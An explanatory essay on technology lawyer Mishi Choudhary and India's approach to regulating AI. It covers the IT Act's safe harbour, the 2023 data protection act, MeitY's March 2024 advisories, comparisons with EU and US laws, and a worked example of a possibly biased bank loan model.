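# Mishi Choudhary on how India should regulate artificial intelligence

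## Choudhary's work and the Indian law behind the debate

Mishi Choudhary is a technology lawyer who practises in New York and New Delhi. In 2010 she founded SFLC.in (Software Freedom Law Center, India), a digital rights organisation. In recent years she has commented in the press and at public events on how India should regulate artificial intelligence. India has governed AI mostly with laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes. The government has added to them piece by piece, with an advisory to technology companies in March 2024, a funding programme called the IndiaAI Mission, and rules on synthetic content in 2026. In her brief remarks on AI, Choudhary assumes her audience knows a good deal of Indian law.

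Choudhary began her career in free software, which anyone may use, study, change and share. She joined the Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC) in New York in 2006 and became its legal director in 2015. Her clients there included the Free Software Foundation, Debian, the Apache Software Foundation and OpenSSL, according to the centre's *Mishi Choudhary Departs SFLC* (2022). The centre has a sister organisation, SFLC.in, whose work includes tracking internet shutdowns. Choudhary also took part in the Indian campaign for net neutrality and against Facebook's Free Basics, a plan to offer a small set of websites without data charges. These details come from IFEX's *Mishi Choudhary*, a flattering biography on the free-expression network's election site.

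She ran SFLC.in as president and executive director until 2017 and is still on its board. SFLC.in began working on AI in 2018, after she had left those roles, so its unsigned texts are good evidence of the organisation's views but weak evidence of hers.

In August 2022 she became senior vice president and general counsel of Virtru, an American company that sells encryption and tools for controlling access to data. She still held the post in February 2026, according to Amanda Brock's *On the ground at India's AI Impact Summit*. Virtru (2022) announced that she would run its legal work, help shape its open source strategy and pursue business abroad. Its customers include US federal agencies, banks, hospitals and defence contractors, according to Virtru's *Meet Our Leadership Team, Board, and Investors*. The job gives her a professional interest in the debate, because strict rules on securing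 personal data tend to create buyers for Virtru's products, and support for open standards helps the company, which promotes one. But she was arguing for privacy and open source long before 2022, and Virtru has no obvious stake in election rules or discrimination law.

### Shreya Singhal and section 66A

Choudhary's best-known Indian case is Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2015. It concerned section 66A of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" or menacing material by computer or phone, or to send a message one knew to be false in order to cause annoyance or inconvenience. The maximum sentence was three years in prison. Shreya Singhal, then a student, petitioned the court in 2012 after police in Maharashtra arrested two young women, one for writing a Facebook post that questioned a shutdown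 of Mumbai and the other for "liking" it.

The court struck the section down. Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution protects speech, and Article 19(2) allows reasonable restrictions only on listed grounds, including public order, defamation and incitement to an offence. The judges held that words such as "annoyance" and "inconvenience" had no settled meaning, so nobody could know in advance what was criminal, and that the section covered a great deal of lawful speech. They also held that the state may restrict discussion and advocacy, however unpopular, only when they reach incitement. The government kept its separate power under section 69A to order websites blocked.

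Choudhary acted for MouthShut, a consumer review site with its own petition before the court. Open's *Mishi Choudhary, Technology Lawyer* (2017) names her as one of the lead counsel for a petition in the case. Several petitioners with their own lawyers shared the win. MouthShut's complaint was mainly about the legal position of platforms, rather than section 66A. Under rules from 2011, a business that disliked a review could write to the site and allege that the review was unlawful. The site then had 36 hours to act or risk being held liable for the review.

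### The IT Act and safe harbour

The IT Act began as a law for electronic commerce and gave legal effect to electronic records and digital signatures. As amended in 2008, it also covers identity theft, cheating by impersonation, obscene material, the government's powers to intercept and block, and the liability of platforms. Parliament did not write it with AI in mind, so lawyers apply its general provisions to AI. For example, experts cited by DW said that India had no specific law on deepfakes but that the IT Act could offer both civil and criminal relief. A fraudster who clones someone's voice to obtain money may be guilty of cheating by impersonation under section 66D, whatever tool made the recording.

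Section 79 contains the safe harbour, which protects intermediaries: services that store, carry or otherwise handle electronic records for other people. Suppose a user uploads a defamatory video and the person in it sues the platform. The platform escapes liability if it meets these conditions:

1. It handled the video for someone else, as an intermediary.
2. It played a limited part. Either it only provided the system on which users' material travels or sits, or it did not start the transmission, choose who received it, or select or alter the content.
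3. It exercised due diligence. The government spells out what this means in rules. Those of 2021 require, among other things, that a platform publish its terms of use and appoint an officer to handle complaints.
4. It did not conspire in the unlawful act or induce it.
5. It removed the video promptly once it had "actual knowledge" that the material was unlawful.

MouthShut's petition concerned the meaning of "actual knowledge". The court held that a platform has it only when it receives a court order or government notification based on grounds that Article 19(2) allows, so a complaint from a business was no longer enough. Otherwise, every platform would have had to judge the merits of each complaint itself, with a strong incentive to delete content before checking.

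A claimant must still prove the underlying wrong against a platform that has lost safe harbour, but losing it is a serious threat. The due diligence condition gives the executive considerable leverage, because the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) can rewrite the rules that platforms must follow to keep their protection without a new statute from Parliament.

Generative AI fits this scheme badly because a chatbot composes its own answers. A chatbot's developer therefore looks less like a carrier of other people's records than a social network does. It is doubtful whether the developer can claim section 79 protection for what its model writes.

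### Constitutional rights and private companies

Most fundamental rights in India's Constitution limit the state. Article 14 forbids "the State" to deny anyone equality before the law, and Article 12 defines the State as Parliament, the central and state governments and legislatures, and other public authorities. No article mentions privacy, but a nine-judge bench of the Supreme Court recognised it as a fundamental right in Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India in 2017, chiefly as part of the guarantee of life and personal liberty in Article 21.

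If a welfare department's software wrongly removed a family from the list for subsidised food, the family could take a constitutional claim directly to a High Court. But if a private employer's hiring software rejected a woman because of her sex, she would usually need a statute that applied to the employer. India has a few such statutes for particular groups and settings, but no general law against discrimination by private companies.

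Some constitutional duties bind private parties as well as the state. Article 15(2) bars discrimination on grounds such as religion, caste and sex in access to shops, hotels and restaurants, whoever owns them. In Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh (2023), a majority of the Supreme Court held that people can enforce their rights under Articles 19 and 21 against private parties. It is hard to predict what this would mean for an AI company. The ruling covers speech, life and liberty, and therefore privacy, but not equality under Article 14, the right that matters most to someone an algorithm has treated unfairly.

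### The 2023 data protection act

Parliament has imposed some privacy duties on private companies by statute. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, a company that handles personal data in digital form must in most cases tell people why it wants the data and get their consent. It must also secure the data, report breaches and erase what it no longer needs. People can ask a company for a summary of the data it holds on them and have that data corrected or deleted. A Data Protection Board can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees.

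In September 2023, SFLC.in's *How ready is India for 'Responsible AI'?* objected that the Act lets the government exempt its own bodies completely and process personal data without express consent for purposes whose legitimacy the government judges itself. The objection to exemptions is sound, because section 17 lets the central government exempt any state body it names, on grounds such as security and public order. SFLC.in also complained that the Act leaves out data minimisation and purpose limitation, the principles that an organisation should collect only the data it needs and use it only for the stated purpose. That complaint goes too far, because section 6 limits consent to a specified purpose and the data necessary for it, although this offers little protection where the state needs no consent.

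The Act also does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. This gap matters more for AI, because developers train models on a great deal of such data from the open web.

Most of the Act's duties do not bind anyone yet. The government issued the rules needed to run it only in November 2025. Under their timetable, the provisions creating the Board took effect at once. Those on consent managers, firms that will handle permissions on people's behalf, were to follow after one year, and the main duties on companies after eighteen months, in May 2027. Until then people must rely largely on section 43A of the older IT Act, which gives compensation when a company is negligent with sensitive personal data. The press coverage listed on SFLC.in's website since the rules came out has a different emphasis from the group's 2023 criticism, with several items on the cost of compliance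 for small firms.

### SFLC.in on AI, 2018 to 2023

SFLC.in has commented on Indian AI policy since June 2018, when NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a discussion paper on a national AI strategy. The paper named healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport as the sectors where the state should promote AI. SFLC.in's *Welcome AI!*, published three weeks later, called the paper a step in the right direction but criticized much of it.

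SFLC.in's longest argument concerned patents. NITI Aayog wanted stronger intellectual property protection for AI applications. SFLC.in replied that large corporations would file claims first and that small developers would be unable to get through the resulting thicket of patents. It relied on James Bessen and Michael Meurer, who had argued from American experience that software patents have vague boundaries and cost more in litigation than they earn.

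Its remarks on rights were shorter but have held up better. SFLC.in objected to proposals for predicting crowd behaviour and monitoring social media in smart cities, and wanted privacy and data protection settled before any such system was deployed. It asked for a data protection law before private companies set up a national data marketplace, which NITI Aayog wanted the government to regulate. It pointed out that NITI Aayog had discussed explainable AI but not the government's own use of AI, which SFLC.in wanted to be transparent to the public. It also doubted that self-regulation would work in cases of gross negligence.

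Over the next few years, some of SFLC.in's work concerned how long the public had to comment on AI policy. NITI Aayog released a working document on responsible AI on 21 July 2020 and initially gave the public ten days to comment. SFLC.in wrote to ask for more time, and the deadline eventually moved to 28 August. A second document, on enforcement, was open for comment from 18 November to 15 December 2020. In January 2021, SFLC.in objected in *Our Comments on “Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll”* that this period was shorter than the 30 days the government's own policy prescribes.

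By 2023 SFLC.in was asking for binding law. Between 4 September and 25 October it published four posts, one on India's readiness for responsible AI, two on cooperation abroad and at home, and one on the national strategy. In the first post, it argued that neither the state nor companies had to follow NITI Aayog's principles, though both were deploying AI quickly. It wanted statutes that would give people a remedy, establish who is accountable and set standards for developers. If the government preferred to leave each sector to its own ministry, SFLC.in asked it to at least publish the operating procedures so that outsiders could check them.

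That post's main example of bias is COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, but SFLC.in misreported the finding. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among people who reoffended, the tool had wrongly rated white defendants as low risk nearly twice as often as black defendants. SFLC.in wrote instead that white offenders had gone on to commit felonies nearly twice as often. The post's legal argument does not depend on this example, and it was correct that the NITI Aayog principles had no binding force.

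Neither the 2018 comment nor the opening post of 2023 names an author. Choudhary may have contributed to them, but nothing in either text shows that she did.

### What Choudhary herself has said

No signed column by Choudhary on AI regulation has come to light, though a newspaper piece could easily escape notice. Her known statements on the subject are these:

- **31 May 2024, India Today.** She discussed deepfakes, elections and two government advisories on AI. SFLC.in's *Deepfakes in poll season* summarises her comments and quotes one phrase, a call for "a more thoughtful regulation".
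- **25 November 2024, New Delhi.** She opened an SFLC.in event on AI risk and regulation. The Quint's *SFLC.IN Hosts Dialogue on AI* (2024) quotes her at some length, as does Outlook Business' *SFLC.IN Hosts Dialogue Around AI Risks Regulations and Licensing*. She asked for "pro-innovation regulations, but not at the cost of human rights", and added equity and the environment.
- **Undated, The Hindu BusinessLine.** She set out the obligations that even light-touch regulation should contain. SFLC.in's *India needs better regulatory oversight for AI, not a new law* gives them in summary.
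- **Undated, Economic Times.** This was an interview on deepfakes and elections, which SFLC.in's *Mishi Choudhary in Conversation With Economic Times on AI, Deepfake and Elections* reports in paraphrase.
- **18 February 2026, New Delhi.** She spoke at the India AI Impact Summit, on a panel about how open source can make companies and public bodies less dependent on particular AI suppliers. OpenUK's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the group that hosted the panel, paraphrases her as saying that sovereignty requires collaboration across borders.

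In 2023, she also appeared on Forcepoint's *Privacy*, a two-part podcast about encryption, the right to be forgotten and the prospects for an American federal privacy law. It is useful background on her views on data, but it is not about Indian AI regulation.

The only extended quotation from Choudhary is three sentences from her November 2024 speech. The Quint was the event's media partner and ran its report as partner content, so the quotation is probably accurate, but no journalist challenged her on it. For her newspaper remarks, a reporter chose what to use and SFLC.in then condensed the result. These summaries are a fair guide to the subjects she raised but a poor basis for arguments about her wording. For instance, the phrase "even a light-touch approach" in the BusinessLine summary could be hers, the reporter's or SFLC.in's.

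## The 2024 advisory and whether India needs an AI law

In April 2023 the Indian government told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. Less than a year later it told technology companies to get its permission before releasing certain AI models, then dropped the demand after two weeks. Choudhary made her best-known remarks on how India should legislate a few months later.

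### The March 2024 advisories

In February 2024 a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist, and the user posted the answer on X. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, accused Google of breaking IT Act rules and criminal law. Google responded that the chatbot was not always reliable on political topics. Chandrasekhar replied that unreliability did not exempt a company from the law.

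On 1 March MeitY issued an advisory on "unreliable" AI to all intermediaries and platforms, and on 15 March it replaced the advisory with a milder version. The law firm JSA's note *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* connects the first advisory to the Gemini dispute and to a December 2023 advisory on deepfakes.

| What MeitY asked of companies | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable models | Yes | No |
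| Label such models to warn users that the output may be wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the integrity of elections | Yes | Yes |
| Put a permanent identifier on synthetic media that could mislead people | Yes | Yes |
| Report to the ministry on the steps taken | Yes | No |

The first version was very broad. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called it a "rushed foray" into regulation. All language models make mistakes, so a strict official could have called any of them unreliable. MeitY also gave no criteria for granting permission and no deadline for its decisions. A start-up in Bengaluru with a chatbot for farmers could not have known whether it needed permission or would have to reapply each time it updated the model.

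On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only large platforms, not start-ups, needed permission. This reassured some people, but the exemption appeared only in the minister's post, and the advisory still covered everyone. Chandrasekhar also described the process as an insurance policy for companies that consumers might otherwise sue. This was a weak argument, because under the IT Act a ministry's approval of a model does not protect the company from lawsuits.

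Industry objected strongly. South Asian Voices' *India's Evolving AI Odyssey* (2024) quotes Rohit Kumar, founder of the policy firm Quantum Hub, who thought the permission requirement would have "severely reduced speed to market". Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the reversal as evidence of the government's agility. Both articles overstate the change by saying that MeitY withdrew or retracted the advisory. The ministry dropped the permission requirement and the report but kept the rest, and companies still had to comply at once, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*.

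### Whether an advisory can create legal duties

IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. To change what platforms must do to keep safe harbour, the government must publish rules in the official gazette and lay them before Parliament, but it did neither in March 2024.

MeitY presented the advisory as an application of its 2021 rules on due diligence. This was reasonable for part of the advisory, since the rules already required platforms to try to keep unlawful material off their services. But the rules did not require anyone to get permission before launching software, and the ministry would need a new rule or statute to create that duty.

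The permission requirement also had a constitutional problem. Article 19(2) lets the state restrict speech only by law, and in Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala (1986) the Supreme Court held that education department circulars with no statutory basis did not qualify as law. An Indian developer could have used that precedent to challenge the requirement. Google would have been in a weaker position, because Article 19 protects only citizens. It is hard to say how a court would have ruled, since whether a chatbot's answers count as anyone's speech is unsettled. MeitY dropped the requirement before a case could test it.

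Large companies had good reason to comply with the advisory anyway. Google owns YouTube, which relies on safe harbour, and a dispute with MeitY over due diligence could have put that protection at risk. A company that only develops models had less to lose, because it may never have qualified for safe harbour.

MeitY has continued to work this way. In the summer of 2026 it sent WhatsApp a notice about its new username feature. According to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the ministry gave the company three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79 and the 2021 rules. It also asked WhatsApp to delay the Indian launch until consultations were finished. The feature did not involve AI, but the ministry was again using safe harbour to hold up a product that no rule required it to approve.

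In an India Today interview in May 2024, Choudhary called for "a more thoughtful regulation", which suggests that she was unhappy with the government's approach that year. But there is no known statement by her on the permission requirement itself.

### Choudhary's remarks to The Hindu

In June 2024 Choudhary spoke to The Hindu about the lack of Indian rules written specifically for generative AI. SFLC.in's *Stringent regulations could hinder growth of AI in India* quotes her as saying that the government "should be ready to update existing laws" to protect the public interest and prevent future harm. She also said that regulation "must be dynamic", so that AI principles "are embedded in the organisations deploying AI systems".

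The Hindu's *Overly strict regulations could hinder AI growth in India, caution experts* quotes Choudhary twice, but she does not make the headline's point in either remark. The article also describes a public interest petition in the Delhi High Court, which complained that the law was moving at "a snail's speed" while technology advanced quickly. Her remarks are closer to the petition than to the headline, though she did not ask for anything as sweeping as a ban or a licensing requirement.

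Banking illustrates how her approach could work. Nadkarni reports that the Reserve Bank of India, which already supervises lenders, published draft guidance in June 2026 on the risks of the models they use, including AI systems bought from other companies. Under such guidance, a bank that used a bought system to reject loan applications would have to manage the system's risks even though another company built it. The regulator needs no AI statute for this, and the duty falls on the organisation that deploys the system, as Choudhary wanted.

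Recruitment is harder because no regulator supervises private employers' hiring software the way the Reserve Bank supervises lenders, and India has no general discrimination law for Parliament to update. SFLC.in reports that the obligations Choudhary listed for BusinessLine include a bar on algorithmic discrimination against consumers. Some of those obligations would need new legislation, whether as an AI law or as an amendment to an existing law.

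It is also unclear who should make regulation "dynamic". Parliament last overhauled the IT Act in 2008. A ministry can change its rules in months and issue an advisory overnight, but in March 2024 MeitY moved so fast that it had to correct itself twice in two weeks. A sensible compromise would be for Parliament to set the duties and regulators to update the technical details after public consultation. This would fit Choudhary's remarks, though she is not known to have proposed it.

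Choudhary's phrase "update existing laws" most naturally means that India does not need a separate AI law. The BusinessLine headline, "not a new law", summed up the views of a group of experts that included her. By contrast, the lawyer Pavan Duggal explicitly asked for a dedicated statute in The Tribune's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate*, calling the IT Act "thoroughly inadequate" for AI and the data protection act "not at all adequate".

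Choudhary's view on this point was common in India at the time. Carnegie Endowment's *India’s AI Regulation Journey* (2025), a podcast episode on research by Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu, reports broad agreement among the people they studied that India should strengthen its existing laws and did not need an AI-specific one, but disagreement about how large the gaps in those laws were and whether self-regulation would be enough. Choudhary's list of obligations puts her among those who wanted more than voluntary promises.

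### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union chose a single law, the AI Act of 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, based mainly on what people use them for. Interoperable Europe's *EU pioneers global AI governance with AI Act* (2024) lists these levels as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

The top tier covers banned uses, such as social scoring, or rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties. Business Standard's examples are education, critical infrastructure, access to essential services, and AI built into products such as cars and medical devices. Companies must assess these systems before release and keep reviewing them afterwards. Companies' main duty for limited-risk systems is to be open about them, so they must tell people when they are talking to a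 chatbot. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no new duties. The largest fines are for banned uses and reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

MeitY's first advisory was stricter than EU law in one respect. In the EU, a developer does not need government permission to launch a general chatbot such as Gemini, which is not automatically classed as high-risk. Even for most high-risk uses, the company carries out the assessment itself. The EU requires much more paperwork than India does, but it set out companies' duties in a statute, with definitions and a timetable.

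The EU has since amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). Nobody yet knows, therefore, how these duties, the central part of the Act, work in practice.

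No known statement by Choudhary addresses the AI Act. SFLC.in's *EU’s landmark AI Act has the world watching with a hawk eye* takes its title from an Economic Times article in which she appeared, but the remarks it quotes are about India's data protection rules, which the government had not yet issued. She connected the rules with the opposition's complaints about surveillance, thought they could "seriously impact India's reputation as a reliable IT leader", and hoped the government would reconsider them. This is a commercial argument for privacy, since India sells software and data services abroad and foreign clients may not want their data in a country where the state can easily read it.

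### The case for waiting

Many Indian officials and lawyers have argued that the country should not hurry. In May 2024 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, told an industry conference that India could benefit from regulating later by learning from other countries' mistakes. Inc42's *India’s AI Regulations Won’t Deter Innovation* reports the speech. AsiaGlobal Online also published an argument that India can wait and watch. A detailed law can become outdated quickly, and Parliament may take years to amend it.

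Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer and columnist, objects to borrowing rules from richer countries. There are good economic reasons for this objection. A tool that misses some tumours may be worse than the care patients already get in a city with plenty of radiologists, but it could save lives in a district with none. Keeping it off the market until it meets a European standard could mean those lives are lost. Compliance costs are also harder for a small Indian company to bear than for Google.

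But poverty can also be a reason for stricter rules. A family that depends on subsidised food has more to lose from a faulty algorithm than a middle-class applicant for a credit card, and is less able to hire a lawyer. The radiology example concerns a service that people would otherwise go without, so it does not justify lighter rules for a company that uses AI to reject people for jobs or loans that are already available. India may therefore need different rules from Europe's, and in some areas tougher ones.

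Choudhary's remarks to The Hindu hold up fairly well against Matthan's objection, because India can update its statutes without copying the EU. The objection applies more strongly to her list for BusinessLine. Its items on performers, dead celebrities and elections closely resemble laws that California passed in 2024, and its wording on algorithmic discrimination resembles a Colorado law of the same year. These ideas may still suit Indian conditions, but someone would need to show that they do. For example, an Indian rule on discrimination would have to address caste, which an AI system can infer from a surname.

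The argument for waiting to learn from other countries has weakened with time. India would now have to wait until at least 2028 for evidence on Europe's high-risk duties, and companies are already using AI on Indian customers. Choudhary's call for the government to be "ready" fits this situation better than waiting for foreign results, because it lets regulators act on harms they can already see and leave the rest for later.

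### From the 2025 guidelines to a proposed law

The government at first stayed with existing law. On 5 November 2025 MeitY published its non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines, which set out seven principles and recommendations in six areas. They recommend that the government review existing laws for gaps on matters such as liability and copyright, and create an AI Governance Group supported by an expert committee. On 19 December the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not yet need a single AI law for all sectors, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The government's position was close to Choudhary's 2024 position on the form of regulation, but the guidelines lacked the binding obligations she wanted.

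Six months later the government changed its mind. On 11 June 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, told the Press Trust of India that the country needed an AI-specific law because Parliament had passed the IT Act in a very different world. On 3 July Krishnan, who had praised the advantages of regulating late, agreed that "probably the time has come" for a separate law. In The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), he said the ministry had so far used the IT rules and other existing provisions to deal with concerns about AI. He would not say when a law might appear.

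On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, with a focus on safety. Vaishnaw wanted a "techno-legal solution", arguing that legislation alone could not govern AI, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Vaishnaw expected industry to take primary responsibility for the risks. On 23 October the minister went further, saying the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). Vaishnaw named banking and insurance among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but did not describe any duties for them.

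The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on recent progress in AI. New models could well justify rewriting a section on safety, but more will arrive during any consultation, so the government will have to publish a paper it expects to revise.

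Choudhary has made no known comment on the 2026 proposal. Whether it departs from what she asked for in 2024 depends partly on how the government drafts it. Nadkarni suggests the AI provisions could become part of a long-running revision of the IT Act. Parliament would then be updating an existing law, as Choudhary recommended, even if ministers called the result a new one.

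## What AI companies and publicly funded AI should owe people

Choudhary told The Hindu BusinessLine that even light-touch regulation should impose obligations. SFLC.in lists seven: safety, transparency towards consumers, reporting, clearer privacy safeguards, protection for performers and dead celebrities, election integrity, and a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" against consumers. It lists them in a single sentence and doesn't say which companies would owe these duties or how they would be enforced.

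### The American origin of the list

The wording is almost identical to a 2024 client alert by the law firm White & Case about new AI laws in the United States. The alert lists the first six items, in the same order, as the subjects of California's AI bills. The seventh matches its description of Colorado's AI Act, except that White & Case wrote "protected characteristics" and SFLC.in wrote only "characteristics". The missing word matters because every lending or hiring decision depends on some characteristic of the applicant.

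The list probably comes from the alert or another text about American law, though this is an inference. Choudhary, who practises in New York, could have taken it from there, as could the reporter or SFLC.in. She may also have been describing what American states had done, as an example of what a light-touch law can contain. The list is therefore decent evidence of the subjects she thinks India should cover, but not a worked-out programme for India.

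Some of the American laws have fared better than others since 2024. The table combines White & Case's descriptions with later dates, some from the law firm Pillsbury.

| Subject | American law | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reporting | California's SB 1047, which required safety plans and incident reports for the largest models | The governor vetoed it in September 2024. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 |
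| Consumer transparency | California's AI Transparency Act, on labels and detection tools for AI-made content | Legislators moved its start from January to 2 August 2026 |
| Privacy | California's AB 1008, on personal information in AI systems | Took effect in January 2025 |
| Performers and dead celebrities | California's AB 2602 and AB 1836 | Took effect in January 2025 |
| Election integrity | California's AB 2655, on deceptive election content | A federal judge struck it down in August 2025 |
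| Algorithmic discrimination | Colorado's AI Act | Legislators postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and its status since then is unclear |

The laws on privacy and performers passed most easily. Colorado's discrimination law, which would matter to far more people, had not taken effect two years after the state passed it.

### What Indian law already provides

A safety duty would make developers answerable to anyone their systems might injure. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) points to the Consumer Protection Act, 2019 and the general law of negligence, which may allow people to seek compensation when an AI system malfunctions. But both apply mainly after harm has occurred, and neither specifies the tests a company must run on a medical chatbot before releasing it. The consumer statute also excludes free services, which is a serious gap because so many people use chatbots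 without paying.

Companies that use AI owe transparency to the people who deal with it. In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their condition must tell them so and explain how to reach a human, unless a health professional has reviewed the message. India now has labelling rules for synthetic media but no general rule that a company must tell people when software has answered their question or decided their application.

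Reporting is the vaguest item, because SFLC.in does not say who would receive the reports. Since 2022, India's national cyber security agency, CERT-In, has required companies to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. But that rule does not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice without having been hacked. The government's November 2025 guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents, and EY's *AI governance guidelines* praises the idea for adding no new compliance burden. But if reporting is voluntary, the database will probably miss the failures companies most want to hide.

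India's data protection act will cover many privacy issues once its main duties take effect in May 2027. It still needs a clarification like California's AB 1008, which confirms that privacy law covers personal information an AI system can output. For example, if a woman asks a company to erase her phone number but its chatbot can still produce the number, the Indian act does not specify whether the company must retrain the model.

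Performers have more protection than most people. Indian courts have stopped businesses from using living celebrities' voices and faces without consent, including in a 2024 Bombay High Court case brought by the singer Arijit Singh over AI voice cloning. In 2023, however, the Delhi High Court refused to block a film about the late actor Sushant Singh Rajput, holding that his rights to privacy and publicity had ended at death. California's AB 1836 gives a dead performer's estate control over digital replicas, and India would need a statute to do the same. Such a law seems the least urgent item on the list, since it would mainly help wealthy families and could make films about real people harder to produce.

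Platforms and campaigns would owe the election duties to voters and candidates. Election law and the IT rules already cover some of these duties.

The largest gap is in protection against discrimination. India has statutes that protect particular groups, such as people with disabilities and people living with HIV. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence in Indian workplaces* finds that these statutes contain broad principles against discrimination in hiring but no specific means of holding employers accountable for algorithmic bias. Lending has a similar problem.

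### A rejected loan application

Suppose a private bank uses a model to screen applications for small business loans. It rejects 30% of applicants nationally but 60% in four districts. A tailor in one of those districts applies, and the bank turns her down.

She can learn a little about her own case. Under the Reserve Bank's fair practices code, banks should give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing, so she might get a letter saying her credit score was too low. She can get her credit report and have mistakes corrected. From May 2027 she can also ask for a summary of the personal data the bank holds on her. But none of this would reveal the 60% figure, which concerns other applicants.

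The data protection act gives her no right to an explanation and has no specific rules on automated decisions, as two law students, Utkarsh and Harshita, complained in the Deccan Herald. She would be better protected in the European Union, whose highest court held in the 2023 Schufa case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Such scores therefore fall under special safeguards in EU data protection law. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, has compared that ruling with MeitY's March 2024 advisory, which gave people no new way to complain about harm from a biased system.

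If a journalist obtained and published the rejection rates, the tailor's legal position would barely improve. She cannot simply use the constitutional right to equality against a private bank. The Reserve Bank's code forbids banks to discriminate by sex, caste or religion in lending, but it does not mention districts. If most residents of the four districts were Dalits or Muslims, she would have a good argument to put to the regulator that the model was using their addresses as a stand-in for caste or religion. But the Reserve Bank's 2021 ombudsman scheme excluded complaints about a lender's commercial judgment, and no statute clearly entitles her to compensation. The June 2026 draft guidance on model risk would make the bank accountable to the Reserve Bank rather than to her.

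The bank may have a good defence. Perhaps floods ruined many businesses in those districts and borrowers stopped repaying. To check, someone would have to compare rejection rates for applicants with similar incomes, debts and repayment records. If the bank rejected 32% of these applicants in the four districts and 30% elsewhere, finances would explain most of the gap. If it still rejected 50% in the four districts, it would need to give another reason. The tailor cannot run this comparison, because the bank has the data.

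The duties Choudhary proposes could help the applicant, depending on how Parliament drafted them. A transparency rule could require the bank to tell her that a model had assessed her and which facts counted against her. A reporting rule could require the bank to send its rejection rates for each district to the Reserve Bank every year. A bar on algorithmic discrimination would give the bank a reason to run the comparison before it used the model, and could give her a legal claim if it did not.

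Copying Colorado's 2024 act would achieve only part of this. The act covers lending and would give rejected applicants reasons and a chance to appeal. But only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and it protects people on grounds such as race and religion, not address. If India copied the act, the tailor would still depend on an official to act and to prove the link between her district and her caste or religion.

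Karnataka's law on gig workers, such as delivery riders and drivers, requires platforms to explain how their automated systems set pay and use customer feedback. According to IAPP, the explanations must be in simple language and in Kannada, English or another language listed in the Constitution. Platforms must also take steps to prevent these systems from discriminating on grounds that include caste, religion and place of birth. The law doesn't cover borrowers, but it shows that an Indian legislature can impose such duties without waiting for a general AI law.

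### The IndiaAI Mission

The government can more simply impose duties on companies that want its money by making them a condition of funding. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, about $1.3 billion, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Nearly half, about Rs 4,568 crore, is for computing capacity, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). The original budget set aside only Rs 20.46 crore, or 0.2%, for the mission's Safe and Trusted AI component.

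The computing programme's first target was 10,000 GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. By June 2026, more than 38,000 were available at subsidised rates of around 65 rupees per GPU per hour, according to Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*. One consultant told Singh that the government's vouchers typically cover 40% to 60% of a user's computing costs. Start-ups, researchers, universities and government agencies can apply.

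Singh reports that officials allocate GPUs based on eligibility, hours requested and the subsidy needed, with an extra review for larger requests. None of these criteria concerns the people a company will use its model on. Individual contracts may contain other terms, but there is no sign of a general requirement that recipients test for discrimination or report serious failures. The experts Singh interviewed had other complaints, including seven-day limits on GPU leases and the small budget for datasets.

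Some public benefit may come through licensing. Sarvam AI, a start-up, trained two language models on subsidised computing. It released them under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, according to Mittal (2026) in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Brock, who was at the February summit, wrote that the models had proprietary licences and that Sarvam had only promised to open them later. Both accounts can be right if Sarvam changed the licence after the summit, as Mittal's date of March suggests. It is unclear whether the government required the change. Other developers can benefit from the licence, but it gives no remedy to a farmer who loses a crop because of bad advice from one of the models.

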